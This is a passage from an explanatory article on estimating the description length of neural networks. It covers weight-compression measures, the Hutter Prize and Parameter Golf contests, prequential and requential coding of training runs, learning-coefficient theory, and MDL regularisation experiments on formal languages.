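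They applied QuBD to 100 trained image networks with up to 100 million weights. The top planes were simpler than random ones, while the lower planes looked completely random. This fits with their rounding test on five finished networks, where accuracy held up reasonably well without retraining down to somewhere between 6 and 4 bits. In networks that learned to classify pictures of clothing, more training data brought higher accuracy and lower complexity. The complexity of the largest network, with 13.7 million weights, fell to about 5% of its starting value. In a grokking experiment on addition modulo 97, complexity stayed high until the network generalised and then fell.

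That last curve differs from the one DeMoss and colleagues found, which first rises, because the two methods treat the untrained network differently. QuBD gives the network's random weights the maximum score, whereas DeMoss and colleagues can round away most of the digits in those weights because the loss hardly depends on them.

Neither number is the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights. Untrained weights normally come from a random-number generator, so a short program containing the generator and its seed can print them exactly. Their Kolmogorov complexity is therefore small, and training is more likely to raise it than to lower it. QuBD can't detect the generator, just as gzip can't detect that a file contains the digits of π.

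For large networks, QuBD isn't an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. A bit plane containing one bit from each of 16 million random weights takes about 16 million bits to write down. It contains a million 4-by-4 blocks, but only 65,536 different blocks are possible. Even if the table listed 40 bits for each of these, the estimate would be less than 3 million bits, because BDM counts how often each block occurs but does not record where. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues note that the estimate becomes uninformative once nearly all the possible blocks have appeared, which takes about 2.4 million random weights. They also warn that adding up the planes separately can make the estimate too high, because it ignores any information the planes share.

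The rounding can also make the weights look simpler than they are. QuBD spaces its 256 values evenly between the smallest and largest weight. If one weight is 10 and all the others lie between −1 and 1, the others all have the same top bit, so the top plane looks extremely simple whatever the network has learned. A figure such as 5% is therefore hard to interpret as an amount of information, but changes in it can still help track one network through training.

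Other estimators gave different results for the same networks. On the clothing pictures, neither gzip nor BDM applied to the signs of the weights showed a meaningful relationship with accuracy. For a Tiny-ViT trained on CIFAR-10, the Mosaic-of-Motifs study used BDM and estimated the complexity of the trained weights at 100% of that of the initial weights, while QuBD showed complexity falling as the same type of network learned the same task.

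### Building repetition into the weights

Mosaic-of-Motifs (MoMos) avoids much of this uncertainty by forcing the weights into a form with a known short description. It divides the n weights into m blocks of s weights each and allows only k different blocks, called motifs. After every training step, the procedure picks existing blocks at random as the motifs, adds one that is all zeros, and replaces every block with the nearest motif. With q bits per weight, the description length is at most

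$$ksq + m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil + c$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to list the motifs, the second is the number needed to record which motif goes where, and c is the length of the program that puts them together. For a network of 200,000 weights with blocks of two and 5,000 motifs, the motifs take 320,000 bits and the arrangement takes 1.3 million. Together they take about a quarter of the original 6.4 million bits.

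With blocks of two and 5% as many motifs as blocks, Tiny-ViT reached 86.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.56% for the unconstrained network, and its description was about a third as long. That length is a valid upper bound, but not an especially low one. In the same study, a version with plain 4-bit weights was about as accurate, and its description was an eighth as long as the original's.

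The bound also doesn't count the bits that an entropy code could save by giving shorter indices to the most-used motifs. As training went on, the networks used some motifs much more than others. In one Tiny-ViT run, the most-used tenth of the motifs filled 22% of the blocks after the first pass through the data and 35% after 200 passes.

The study's 2-bit ResNet20 shows why the second part of the code matters. By the BDM estimate, its weights had only 2% of the complexity of its random starting weights, which would make it by far the simplest ResNet20 in the precision comparison, but its accuracy was only 13.4%.

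### Contests that count the model

Some competitions make the size of the model part of the rules. The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter launched in 2006, rewards people for compressing a fixed extract of English Wikipedia. Since 2020, the extract has been the first billion bytes. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, so an entrant can't hide the text in the program. The program has to finish within roughly 50 hours on one processor core, with less than 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor.

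In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won the Hutter Prize with a total of about 110.8 million bytes, including the decompressor, or 11.1% of the original text. Llama 2 reached 8.9% in Delétang and colleagues' experiment, but that figure excludes the model's weights. At that rate, it would have to compress about 15 gigabytes of text to save as many bytes as the weights take up.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, put a cap on the model instead of adding it to the score. Under OpenAI's terms, the weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. Everyone used the same web text, from a dataset called FineWeb. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text. Entrants who wanted to consult training data during the test had to fit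 that into the 16 megabytes as well, according to Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries. The organisers' starting model scored 1.22 bits per byte. The best score was 1.0565, according to both Runpod, the cloud company that sponsored the contest, and CodeSOTA's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*. With that score, a full 16-megabyte model and the text it compressed would together take less space than the same text stored at 8 bits per byte, once there were more than about 18 megabytes of similar text.

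Many of the successful methods fit a better network into the same number of bits. Several entrants improved how they rounded the weights after training. One ran the text through two of the layers more than once, which makes the computation deeper without storing more layers. Because size was capped, a smaller file brought no benefit in itself, so entrants had a strong incentive to use the saved bits for a larger network.

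One entry also kept training during the test, adjusting the network to each passage only after scoring it. OpenAI accepted this as within the rules. A receiver could make the same adjustment after decoding the passage, so these changes to the weights would not make the message longer.

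## Coding the training run instead of the weights

A receiver can repeat a whole training run, not just the few updates in that Parameter Golf entry. The sender can then leave out the weights and send only what the receiver needs to train the same network.

Suppose both sides have the inputs, such as the pairs of numbers in the addition task, and the sender wants to transmit the labels, which are the right answers. Beforehand, they agree on the layout of the network, the optimiser (the rule for changing the weights), when to stop training, and a seed for the random-number generator. The seed gives both of them the same starting weights and the same order of examples. They then proceed as follows:

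1. The sender encodes a first block of labels, giving every possible answer the same probability.
2. The receiver decodes the block, and both sides train the network on it.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the predictions of the trained network. The receiver has an identical network, so can decode the block.
4. Both sides train again on all the labels so far, and repeat from step 3 until there are no labels left.

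This is the prequential code, short for "predictive sequential". The statistician Philip Dawid developed the approach behind it in 1984. If B<sub>1</sub>, …, B<sub>K</sub> are the blocks and p<sub>t</sub> is the network after training on the first t of them, the message has length

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \; \sum_{i \in B_{t+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_t(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where x<sub>i</sub> is an input, y<sub>i</sub> is its label and p<sub>0</sub> gives all labels equal probability. The length is the total loss on the labels, each counted before the network has trained on it.

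After the last block, the sender and receiver train once more on the full set. They started from the same weights and used the same examples in the same order, so they finish with the same weights. The receiver then has the network, although the sender never sent its weights. A network with a billion weights takes no more bits to send this way than one with a thousand, as long as its predictions are equally good at every stage.

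In the purest version, every block contains one label. As *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes, that would require training a new network for every label, so researchers use larger blocks. The calculation is often easier for language models because they usually go through their data only once. Each batch of text is new to the model when it predicts it, so adding up the training losses gives the prequential length.

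### Regret as an area

A receiver who already had the final network could decode the same labels from a shorter message. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call the difference the regret of the prequential code:

$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - \sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_K(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

L<sub>preq</sub> is the area under the loss curve when bits per label are plotted against the number of labels coded. The regret is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at the final network's average loss.

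Suppose a network is trained on the table for addition modulo 113. It learns nothing useful from the first 4,000 labels, improves over the next 1,000, and then predicts nearly all the remaining labels correctly.

| Labels | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 | 6.82 | about 27,280 |
| Next 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Last 7,769 | 0.01 | about 78 |
| All 12,769 | | about 30,358 |

Coding all 12,769 labels with the final network would take 0.01 bits per label, or about 128 bits in total. The regret is therefore about 30,230 bits, nearly the full length of the message.

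The total is about a third of the 87,087 bits for the table of answers, but more than 400 times the 72 bits for the expression `(a+b)%113`. The code length measures how quickly this particular learner finds the rule, which can differ greatly from how short the function is. For the same function, a learner that needed only 500 labels to find the rule would produce a message of about 3,400 bits, and one that never found it would produce a message no shorter than the table.

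The invented figures are close to what a real network would give. A sender could transmit the table for Nanda and colleagues' network, and with it the network, in about 26,000 bits, nearly all of them for the training answers. Compressing the weights of such a network with DeMoss and colleagues' method would leave roughly 160,000 to 210,000 bits.

This works only if both sides keep training until the network has got past memorising. The extra passes cost computing time but no bits.

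### Handwritten digits and photographs

In 2018, many people thought that large networks were a problem for MDL, because their weights take far more bits than the labels they predict. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared several codes on two image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs. Both have ten classes and the receiver already has the images, so giving every class equal probability takes log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32, bits per label. The lengths below are in thousands of bits.

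| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (equal probabilities) | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random directions | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
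| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures come from other researchers' networks and count only the weights, so the full messages would be longer. In the "random directions" row, training could move the weights only along a few randomly chosen directions. The MNIST network used 290 directions, and a receiver with the random seed needs only one 32-bit number for each. The variational code is the noisy-weight code that Hinton and van Camp introduced. Its figures are less certain than the others because elsewhere in the paper Blier and Ollivier give a different MNIST length, 24.1 thousand bits, and different accuracies, 95.5% and 61.6%.

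Only the prequential code combined a short message with the accuracy expected of a good network. The variational code's poor results surprised Blier and Ollivier, because its training procedure minimises the length they were measuring. They could not fully explain the results, but suggested that a separate bell curve for each weight may be a poor description of the weights that fit the data.

Classical theory gave no reason to expect such a large gap. For a well-behaved statistical model with d adjustable numbers and n examples, the two-part and prequential codes both eventually add about (d/2) log<sub>2</sub> n bits to the minimum needed to encode the data. For 200,000 weights and the 12,769 answers of the addition table, that would be about 1.4 million bits. Neural networks don't meet the conditions for this result. For example, many different settings of the weights give the same function,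 and standard training also limits overfitting.

The training procedure affected the code length. The shortest code for CIFAR-10 came from a network trained with altered copies of the photographs and with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. The same network trained without these gave a longer code.

The code is also inefficient at the start, when a large network overfits the few labels available. If the network gives the right class a probability of one in a thousand, that label takes about 10 bits, instead of the 3.32 it would take with equal probabilities for all ten classes. The best CIFAR-10 network did worse than equal probabilities for roughly the first thousand labels, and its total message became shorter than the uniform one only after about 5,000. Researchers call this delay the catch-up phenomenon.

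One solution is to encode each block with whichever of several predictors does best on it, and to tell the receiver which one was used. This reduced the CIFAR-10 message from 45,300 to 34,600 bits. With a single network, choosing only how long to train it before each block reduced the message almost as much, to 34,900 bits.

### When the labels are random

An image network can learn to reproduce every training label even if the labels were assigned at random. Blier and Ollivier tested whether this compresses the labels, using the variational code and a small network on MNIST. With the true labels, the message was shorter than under the uniform code, and about half of it described the weights. With random labels, the message settled at the length of the uniform code, and the weights contained no information.

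No other code could have done noticeably better, since random labels, like random strings, almost never have a description much shorter than the labels themselves. The prequential code fails on them because training on earlier random labels doesn't help predict the next one.

The regret on random labels depends on when training stops. If the network goes through the data only once, its predictions end up about as bad as they began, and the regret is close to zero. If it trains until it has memorised every label, the final network needs almost no bits to encode them, and the regret is at least about 199,000 bits. That figure is reasonable because the weights now contain the labels, but it shows that a large regret can come from memorising as well as from learning a rule. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a related quantity that, as Yang and colleagues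 describe it, subtracts the loss on new data instead, so memorised labels do not add to it.

### Is the regret the length of the model?

The complete prequential message is a valid description of the final weights, given everything the sender and receiver agreed on. This is good enough for the addition table. It is nearly useless for ordinary text, because even an excellent model cannot predict exactly what comes next, and the message has to encode whatever the model fails to predict. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 100 million weights on two billion tokens (the units, such as pieces of words, that a model predicts), and the prequential message was longer than the file of weights at 32 bits each.

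People therefore subtract the number of bits needed to encode the data given the weights, and treat the remainder, the regret, as the length of the model. A property of Kolmogorov complexity called symmetry of information justifies this. Apart from a small error, the shortest program for the weights and the data together is as long as the shortest program for the weights plus the shortest program for the data given the weights.

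Finzi and colleagues call this subtraction a heuristic. Both measured lengths are upper bounds on K, but their difference need not be an upper bound on the complexity of the weights. Suppose the weights and data together have a true complexity of 100 bits, and the data have a complexity of 40 bits given the weights, so the weights account for 60. Measurements of 105 and 70 bits would both be valid upper bounds, but their difference is 35, which is less than 60. Even when a program as short as the regret exists, it may take much longer to run than training did.

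Yang and colleagues prove that if the final network fits almost all of its training labels, the expected regret is at least the expected length of the weights, in a code based on how likely the training procedure is to produce each set of weights. In the simplest case, the fit is perfect and the training is repeatable. The labels then determine the weights and the weights determine the labels, so the two contain the same amount of information on average. The regret in this case is the length of the entire message encoding the labels, and no code for the labels can have an average length shorter than the information they contain.

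That code for the weights would be very hard to construct for a real network. The result also doesn't cover language models that train on their text only once, because they still have a substantial loss on that text when training ends.

### Requential coding

Most of the prequential message for a language model records which text the model trained on. A different sample from the same source would usually have produced a model that was about as good. Qiu and colleagues therefore let the sender choose training text that can be described in few bits.

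Their method uses two models. The student is the one that the receiver will end up with. The teacher stays with the sender, and is typically a copy of the same network that trains on real data. Each training step has three parts:

1. Both sides use the shared random numbers to define the same numbered list of candidate batches of text, all drawn from the student's own predictions.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher, and transmits its number.
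3. The receiver regenerates the batch with that number, and both sides train the student on it.

The receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real data. If the two models make identical predictions, the first candidate will always do and the message contains almost nothing. In general, the average number of bits for a step, with teacher Q<sub>t</sub> and student P<sub>t</sub>, is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t) + 2\log_2\!\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)\big) + 5.21$$

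For a batch of hundreds of thousands of tokens, the last two terms are negligible, so the student's description length is approximately the sum of the KL divergences over all training steps.

For example, suppose the student gives sun and rain a probability of one half each, while the teacher gives sun three quarters. To sample one day of the teacher's weather, the sender can go through candidates drawn from the student's distribution, always accepting sun and accepting rain one time in three. Accepted days are then sunny three times as often as rainy. A code based on the student's predictions would take 1,000 bits to specify one exact sequence of 1,000 days. The KL divergence for the same batch is about 189 bits, and the other two terms add about 20.

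The message is a valid code for the student, because a receiver who follows it ends up with exactly the student's weights. It contains no real data, so there is no data length to subtract. However, it does not describe the teacher. A researcher who wants the description length of an existing model has to train a student to imitate it, and the student will differ slightly from that model.

Sending such a message is usually impractical. For the 1,000 days of weather, the sender would have to search through about 2<sup>189</sup> candidates, and the number doubles with each extra bit of KL divergence. Splitting the batch into smaller blocks makes the search easier but lengthens the message. Decoding is easy because the receiver generates only the chosen candidate. To measure the length, researchers skip the search, sample directly from the teacher and add up the KL divergences. They can do this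 because an upper bound on the student's length requires only that the message exists.

### Comparing the two estimates

Qiu and colleagues measured their 100-million-weight models on two collections of web text and one of images. Per token, the requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter than the full prequential code, and it stayed below 4 bits per weight on all three datasets. Even the prequential regret, which leaves out the bits needed to encode the data, was well above the requential code length.

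In experiments by Finzi and colleagues, the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one. Both estimates mostly gave the same ranking of datasets by model length, especially among similar datasets, but this isn't guaranteed. The requential estimate also took 2 to 10 times as long to compute, mainly because the teacher has to keep generating text. Qiu and colleagues report 2.33 times ordinary training, but they count arithmetic operations, and generating text token by token can be slow for the number of operations it uses. Finzi and colleagues recommend the prequential estimate for rough rankings, particularly when somebody has already recorded the losses from an expensive training run.

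Under requential coding, a network with more weights can also have a shorter description. When Qiu and colleagues increased the number of weights about a hundredfold, the code needed to reach a fixed loss became shorter, because the larger models learned more from each token. Storing the weights at any fixed precision would have given the larger models longer descriptions. The requential code is shorter partly because the receiver does more computation to train a larger student.

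The code length also depends on the teacher. Averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps made the code shorter, as did periodically resetting the teacher's weights to the student's and retraining the teacher on real data until it regained its earlier loss. The student isn't updated during this retraining, so the message doesn't grow. Better teachers would probably reduce the length further, so the current figures are upper bounds and may be well above the minimum.

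Even with a perfect teacher, coding the training run would differ from compressing the final weights, because every training step adds bits that stay in the message even if the student later forgets what it learned. DeMoss and colleagues saw the complexity of their networks fall as memorised answers gave way to a rule. The length of a code for the whole training run cannot fall in this way, because the receiver has to go through the memorising stage to reach the final weights.

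## Weight size, loss-landscape volume and the shortest program

Description lengths found by compressing weights or coding a training run depend on the choice of compressor, tolerance or teacher. Theorists have looked for a less arbitrary basis in how far the weights can move before the loss rises, the size of the weights, and the programs a network can run. Their results all rely on assumptions that ordinary trained networks only partly meet.

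### Room to move around the trained weights

Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights took few bits to send when the noise barely increased the error. The same idea works for all the weights at once. Every setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the trained point is surrounded by a region where the loss is at most ε higher. If this region fills a thousandth of the space, about 10 bits are enough to specify it. A smaller ε means a smaller region and more bits.

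How many more depends on the shape of the loss. Here are three losses for a network with two weights, w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, each between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Region where the loss is at most ε | Bits when ε is one millionth | Extra bits each time ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>² | a disc | 20.3 | 1 |
| w<sub>1</sub>² | a strip, because w<sub>2</sub> has no effect | 10.0 | 1/2 |
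| w<sub>1</sub>⁴ | a wider strip | 5.0 | 1/4 |

For small ε, the volume of the region generally follows

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), shown in the last column of the table. A lower LLC means a simpler solution. The whole number m is 1 in all three examples and matters much less than λ.

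In a regular statistical model, every setting of the weights gives different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction, as with the disc. The LLC is then d/2 for d weights, whatever the data. With 200,000 weights, each halving of ε would take another 100,000 bits, which is more than it takes to store the whole table of answers for addition modulo 113.

Neural networks aren't regular, because many changes to their weights leave the predictions almost the same. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with such models. Their LLC can be far below d/2 and can differ between solutions the same network might learn.

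Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this into a two-part code. The sender and receiver agree on a list of candidate networks that is fine enough for every possible network to have a close neighbour on it. A candidate gets a short codeword if a large volume of weights gives nearly the same predictions. The sender transmits a candidate, then encodes n examples with it. The best spacing for the list is an error of about 1/n per example, because this adds up to only about one bit over the whole dataset, and a finer list would lengthen the codewords for almost no gain. Compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data, the message is longer by

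$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. For the addition table, the classical result, with d/2 in place of λ, gave about 1.4 million bits. An LLC of 1,000 would reduce the first term to about 14,000.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that some setting of the weights matches their distribution exactly, and that no outcome has a probability below some fixed minimum. The addition table violates the last assumption because wrong answers have probability zero. Successive words in a text aren't independent, so Urdshals and colleagues treat each stretch of text that fills the model's context as a single example. The bounded remainder could also be large for a network with billions of weights.

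### Testing the LLC on language models

If this theory applies to real language models, those with a higher LLC should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues argue, less formally than in their theorem, that rounding the weights without raising the loss by more than ε should take about (λ/d) log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits per weight. The argument compares only the volume of a rounding cell with that of the low-loss region, so a cell with a small enough volume might still stick out of the region if the region is long and thin.

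They tested the prediction on Pythia language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, using copies saved at many stages of training. For each copy, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer evenly spaced values until the loss had risen by 0.5, which means a typical correct token gets about 0.6 times its former probability.

Copies with a higher estimated LLC needed more values. Straight lines fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, but the researchers left some stages of training out of the fits. In one place they say the line relates the LLC to the number of values, and in another to the number of bits. The theory predicts a straight line only for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values.

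Factorising the layers gave weaker results. The share of weights that had to be kept generally rose with the LLC, but it levelled off late in the training of the largest model, and the researchers report no linear fit. Adding noise in proportion to each weight did more damage when the LLC was higher, as expected. The pattern was less clear when equal noise was added to every weight.

Training time could explain much of the agreement. The estimated LLC rises steadily during training in most of the models, and Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similarly shaped curves. The experiments therefore don't establish that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the number of training steps does.

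The estimates are also doubtful. Nobody can calculate the LLC of a large transformer exactly, so researchers randomly move the weights around their trained values and multiply the average rise in loss by a constant. For Pythia, this gave values in the hundreds. If those values were right, halving the tolerated loss would take only a few hundred more bits for a network with up to billions of weights, which is hard to believe. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values as a serious problem. The estimates also change with a temperature setting that should cancel out in theory, so the researchers compare them only within one model's training run and with the same settings throughout.

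### When the simpler program isn't shorter

Even an exact LLC would not measure program length. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) considers a universal machine that occasionally misreads a symbol of its program, and treats the misreading probabilities as the adjustable weights.

If a single misreading of a symbol makes the answer wrong, a small probability e of misreading raises the loss in proportion to e². The symbol then contributes 1/2 to the LLC, like a weight in a regular model. If the program still gives the right answer after s misreadings of the symbol, the symbol contributes at most 1/(s + 2). A program can tolerate misreadings by doing its calculation several times and taking the majority answer.

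Bayesian learning can therefore favour a program that corrects errors over one that does not, even if the two are equally long and fit the data equally well. Description length alone would rank them equally. It is unknown whether neural network training favours error correction in the same way.

### What random weights compute

Volume also appears in an argument about why trained networks do well on new data. Suppose that somebody fills a network with random weights, rounded to a fixed precision, and looks at which function it computes. If a share 2<sup>−b</sup> of all settings gives the function f, a code based on these shares gives f a codeword of about b bits. A program can go through all the settings, work out the shares and decode the codeword, so

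$$K(f) \le b + c$$

where c covers the layout of the network and the procedure for going through the settings. A function with a large share must therefore have a short program. Adding up all the settings that compute f resembles adding up all its programs, as *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* proposes. If training tends to end at functions with large shares, it will tend to find simple ones.

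The inequality doesn't imply that random weights mostly compute simple functions, though people often summarise it that way. It would still hold if every possible table of answers had the same share, even though almost none of the tables would have a short program. We need experiments to find out whether simple functions dominate in a particular kind of network. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) cites work by Mingard and colleagues that found a preference for simple functions in ordinary networks.

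The inequality also allows functions that have short programs but tiny shares. For example, a very short program can copy a binary number from input to output, but a feed-forward network, which passes its input through each layer once, needs a separate route for every digit. If the network trains only on odd numbers, whose last digit is always 1, nothing in the training data teaches it to copy a 0 in that position.

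The same problem arises whenever a calculation repeats a step. A program can repeat a step 50 times by containing it once, plus a counter, but a feed-forward network, which has no loops, needs 50 copies of the step, each with its own weights. The functions that are simple for such a network are therefore closer to those a small circuit can compute, meaning a fixed arrangement of basic operations without loops, than to those a short program can compute. Consistent with this, Musat describes a 2025 proof by Jacot that the size of the smallest circuit approximating a function sets upper and lower bounds on how small the weights of a feed-forward network for that function can be.

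### Small weights in a network with loops

With loops, program length can take the place of circuit size. Musat's theorem is about transformers that apply the same block of layers over and over. Their context grows by one position with each pass, so they never run out of memory. To measure the size of the weights, Musat raises their absolute values to a power p and adds them up. With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that weight decay usually keeps small. If S(f) is the smallest sum with which such a network can compute a function f, and δ is the spacing between the values that a weight can take, then

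$$\frac{S(f)}{\delta^p}\cdot\frac{\log_2 K(f)}{K(f)} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 \quad \text{as } K(f) \text{ grows}$$

Despite the paper's title, the minimum is therefore proportional to K divided by its logarithm, rather than to K itself.

The fixed spacing is essential because without it, a tiny weight with enough digits could store any amount of information. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) gives the example of a network that memorises *War and Peace* using only small weights. When weights must be multiples of δ, every non-zero weight adds at least δ<sup>p</sup> to the sum, so a network with the smallest possible sum has few non-zero weights.

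Musat proves the theorem in both directions. A program can simulate a network with N non-zero weights from a list of the weights' positions, each of which takes about log<sub>2</sub> N bits. Conversely, a network can store a program's digits in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights in a large, mostly empty grid. A comparatively small circuit reads the grid, and the rest of the network runs the program. A program of L bits takes about L/log<sub>2</sub> L non-zero weights.

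This last figure is accurate only for enormous programs. For a million bits, L/log<sub>2</sub> L is about 50,000, but the formulas in the proof give a grid with about 375,000 non-zero weights. Even at a trillion bits, the construction uses more than twice L/log<sub>2</sub> L non-zero weights. A construction with fewer might exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one for any particular L.

Musat suggests that the result could help explain why networks generalise so well, but the result doesn't show that ordinary weight decay finds short programs. The theorem concerns the smallest weights that could compute f, and training may end with different weights. Musat also proves that, for very complex tasks, minimising the loss plus a weight penalty gives nearly the shortest two-part code, but only if the penalty's strength grows with the logarithm of that code's length. Someone setting up a training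 run doesn't know this length.

The theorem also implies little about networks with random weights. Musat considered increasingly large looped networks with weights drawn independently from the same distribution. Either almost none of these networks has small weights, or almost all of them never output anything. Musat calls this a partial result because it doesn't determine which functions the networks with large weights compute.

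### A Transformer that runs programs

Shaw and colleagues designed a code for the weights instead of relying on their size. They wanted one whose best two-part description of any dataset is at most a constant longer than the best under any other two-part code. Up to a constant, its length is then

$$\min_f \; \big[\, K(f) + L(\text{data} \mid f) \,\big]$$

To do this, they used ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into Transformer weights, to build a Transformer that imitates a universal machine. The program is stored as a row of extra tokens before the input. The values of these tokens are part of the weights, and the remaining weights act as the program's interpreter. The code assigns the weights for a program of |z| bits a length of |z|.

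A real Transformer has a limited number of layers and a limited context, so it can only run programs that need limited time and memory. As these limits grow, the best description length falls to within a constant of the ideal, so Shaw and colleagues call the code asymptotically optimal. The constant includes the length of the interpreter, as it does for K.

This code has no codewords for weights that don't come from the compiler, so it can't be used to train from a random start. Shaw and colleagues therefore designed a second code, based on Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights. Its prior is a mixture of bell curves, so weights take fewer bits when they cluster around a few shared values. They proved that this code is also asymptotically optimal, and ordinary gradient methods can minimise its length. In their construction, all layers share the same weights, so running a program for longer doesn't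 lengthen the description.

To test the second code, they trained Transformers on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. They also used the compiler to build a correct solution by hand. All three networks below got every training example right.

| Starting weights | What training minimised | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy outside the training range |
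|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | loss only | not reported | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built with the compiler | description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The correct network had the shortest description, more than 3,000 times shorter than that of the network that training found from random weights. The correct network therefore scored best on the objective, but the optimiser failed to find it.

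Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a small two-layer network that had to copy its input. Training from random weights again produced a solution with a much longer description than the hand-built one. The mixture had collapsed into a single bell curve, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. They suggest trying optimisers that discourage this collapse, or different codes.

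### Starting from a correct solution

One can test an objective without first solving the search problem by starting optimisation from a correct network. If optimisation then moves to a worse network, the objective must have scored that network as better. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found that, for one simple artificial language, the correct network was an optimum under two-part description length but not under the usual penalties on weight size.

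Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. In the simplest language, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Others consist of correctly matched brackets, nested additions, or sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they had a small network whose predicted probabilities matched the true ones exactly or very nearly.

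They compared penalties on the sum of the absolute weights (L1), the sum of the squared weights (L2) and the network's description length (MDL). Their code writes each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a shorter code than 1117/50,000, even though 1/10 is the larger number. The code length changes in jumps, which rules out gradient methods, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The next table shows how far the final test loss was above the theoretical optimum when only the weights could change.

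| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Nested additions | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| Toy English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

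The choice of penalty hardly mattered for the two counting languages. For the last three, L2 and the unpenalised loss did much worse than MDL, and L1 was clearly worse on two of them.

MDL did not always keep a correct network. In another experiment, the algorithm could also add and remove units and connections. For brackets of two kinds, it replaced the correct 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data. This was an improvement by the MDL criterion, since the total fell by 243 bits, but the new network's test loss was 2% above the optimum. When only the weights could change, the algorithm had found a correct network of 490 bits. If the number of extra bits needed to encode the data grows in proportion to the data, the 490-bit network would have the shorter total with about 19 times as many training examples.

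Abudy and colleagues also tried gradient descent, without MDL, on three of the languages. For brackets of one kind, the test loss started 0.8% above the optimum and rose to 1.0% above it with no penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. They multiplied both penalties by 1. A smaller factor would have pulled the weights toward zero less strongly, so these experiments are weaker evidence against weight decay as people normally use it, with a strength chosen to suit the task.

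None of these runs shows that MDL would find the correct networks from scratch. In a 2022 study that Abudy and colleagues describe, a genetic search with MDL learned several artificial languages perfectly but failed on one with two kinds of brackets because of limits in the search. Genetic search also takes a lot of computation. Each run in the newer study used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours to optimise networks that take at most a few thousand bits to describe, while the gradient-descent experiments finished in under an hour on a personal computer.

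## Whether a shorter description predicts better performance on new data

In the experiments with artificial languages, minimising description length usually kept networks that predicted new strings well. Learning theory shows more generally that if a rule has a short description and makes few errors on its training examples, it will probably make few errors on new examples from the same source. The proof doesn't depend on what makes the description short.

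### A guarantee from a code fixed in advance

Suppose somebody chooses a rule for classifying examples before seeing any data. Its test error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Its training error is the share it gets wrong among n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error looks much better than the test error through luck:

$$\Pr(\text{test error} - \text{training error} > t) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

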